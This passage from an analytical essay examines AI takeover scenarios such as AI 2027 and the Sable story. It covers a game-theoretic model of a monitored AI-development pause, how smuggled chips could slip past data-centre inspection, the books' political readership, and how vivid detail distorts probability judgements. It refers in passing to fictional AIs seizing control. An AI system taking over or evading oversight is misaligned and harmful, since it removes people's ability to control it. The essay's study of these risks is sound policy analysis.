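Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1 and T at 3.2, which makes the logarithm 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times the rate, so each country will accept a rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

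| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never begins if monitoring costs twice as much. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it lasts 10.9 months. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, cooperation would become more valuable and the agreement would last 25.5 months. But if the follower has as many chips as the leader, from the start it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement fails at the original monitoring cost.

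These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and costs instead of estimating them. The model also treats even a temporary lead as decisive, although in its own calibration a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader only for a while, and the leader still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating that the model counts as deterred would also still probably succeed. At the start, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, so a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

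The direction of the result is more believable than the dates. If research pauses but chip production continues, anyone who later breaks the pause has a better start because more chips are available. In the equations, the time to respond stops shrinking if the follower's computing power stops growing. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested limiting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue more slowly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

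Cheap monitoring would also help. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The first equipment for checking these centres would cost less than $10 billion. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips probably could not keep up.

That is reasonable if progress depends on total computing power, as it mostly does in *AI 2027*. But Epoch AI counts more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, so 1 per cent is still about 150,000. A group that gathered them all would have three quarters of what Sable used. The same inspection system could therefore be good enough if takeoff is continuous but fail to prevent a jump.

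### Who has read the stories?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on the New York Times best-seller list of 5 October 2025. The book's website carries praise from former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and from Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, who called on governments to act together.

The clearest political use of the book is by Brad Sherman, a member of the US House of Representatives, who held it up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. His office's page on the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* quotes the book's title as a summary of the danger and adds that Soares advised on the bill. But Sherman had been giving speeches about such risks since at least 2007, so the book didn't persuade him that they exist. The same page describes any future pause in AI development, which is the book's remedy, as unlikely.

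*AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President J. D. Vance, according to the summary of the Kokotajlo interview. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the scenario became famous worldwide and correctly predicted how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. The correct forecast probably gave Kokotajlo's group a larger audience for its policy proposals. But readership is weak evidence of agreement, and *AI 2040* soon drew criticism from people who want faster AI development. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers".

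Many people will also know these stories from videos. The AI in Context version of Sable leaves out parallel scaling, the assumption Alexander objected to, but has the same conclusion.

A frightening story can also put people off. MacAskill describes talking to someone who worries about AI takeover and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in Time magazine was a big factor. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a story linked to one drastic policy can reduce support for others.

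Researchers have done little to measure how such arguments change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one attempt, in which audience members at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 said before and after the talk how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. A survey like this can measure a change in opinion, but it can't separate the effect of a story from that of the arguments and discussion around it. Researchers could test this better by giving some people a scenario and others the same argument without a plot, then questioning both groups again months later.

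### Why detail persuades, and why it can still help

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because everything in the original must still happen, along with the added detail. "An AI takes over" is therefore at least as likely as "an AI takes over after a night on 200,000 GPUs". People often judge the detailed version more likely because the detail supplies a cause and makes the event easier to imagine.

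The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this even among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required two events instead of one.

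The opposite mistake is to disprove one story and conclude that the danger has gone. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, divided equally among a hundred different routes. Each route has a probability of 0.2 per cent, so ruling one out lowers the total to 19.8 per cent. An objection that applies to many routes matters much more. Doubts about parallel scaling weaken stories like Sable's first night, but they barely affect a scenario in which thousands of separate AIs do research for a year.

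Concrete scenarios are still worth writing because they make weak steps harder to hide. The AI Futures Project says it wanted to work events out step by step instead of relying on abstractions. *AI 2027* gives a number of copies, a thinking speed and a date, which makes it easier to test than a forecast of "rapid progress". Readers can check the arithmetic and later compare the dates with events. The Sable story also gives specifics (200,000 GPUs, 16 hours and a parallel scaling law), so critics could identify the assumption they rejected, and researchers can compare it with what happens when real AIs run on more machines.
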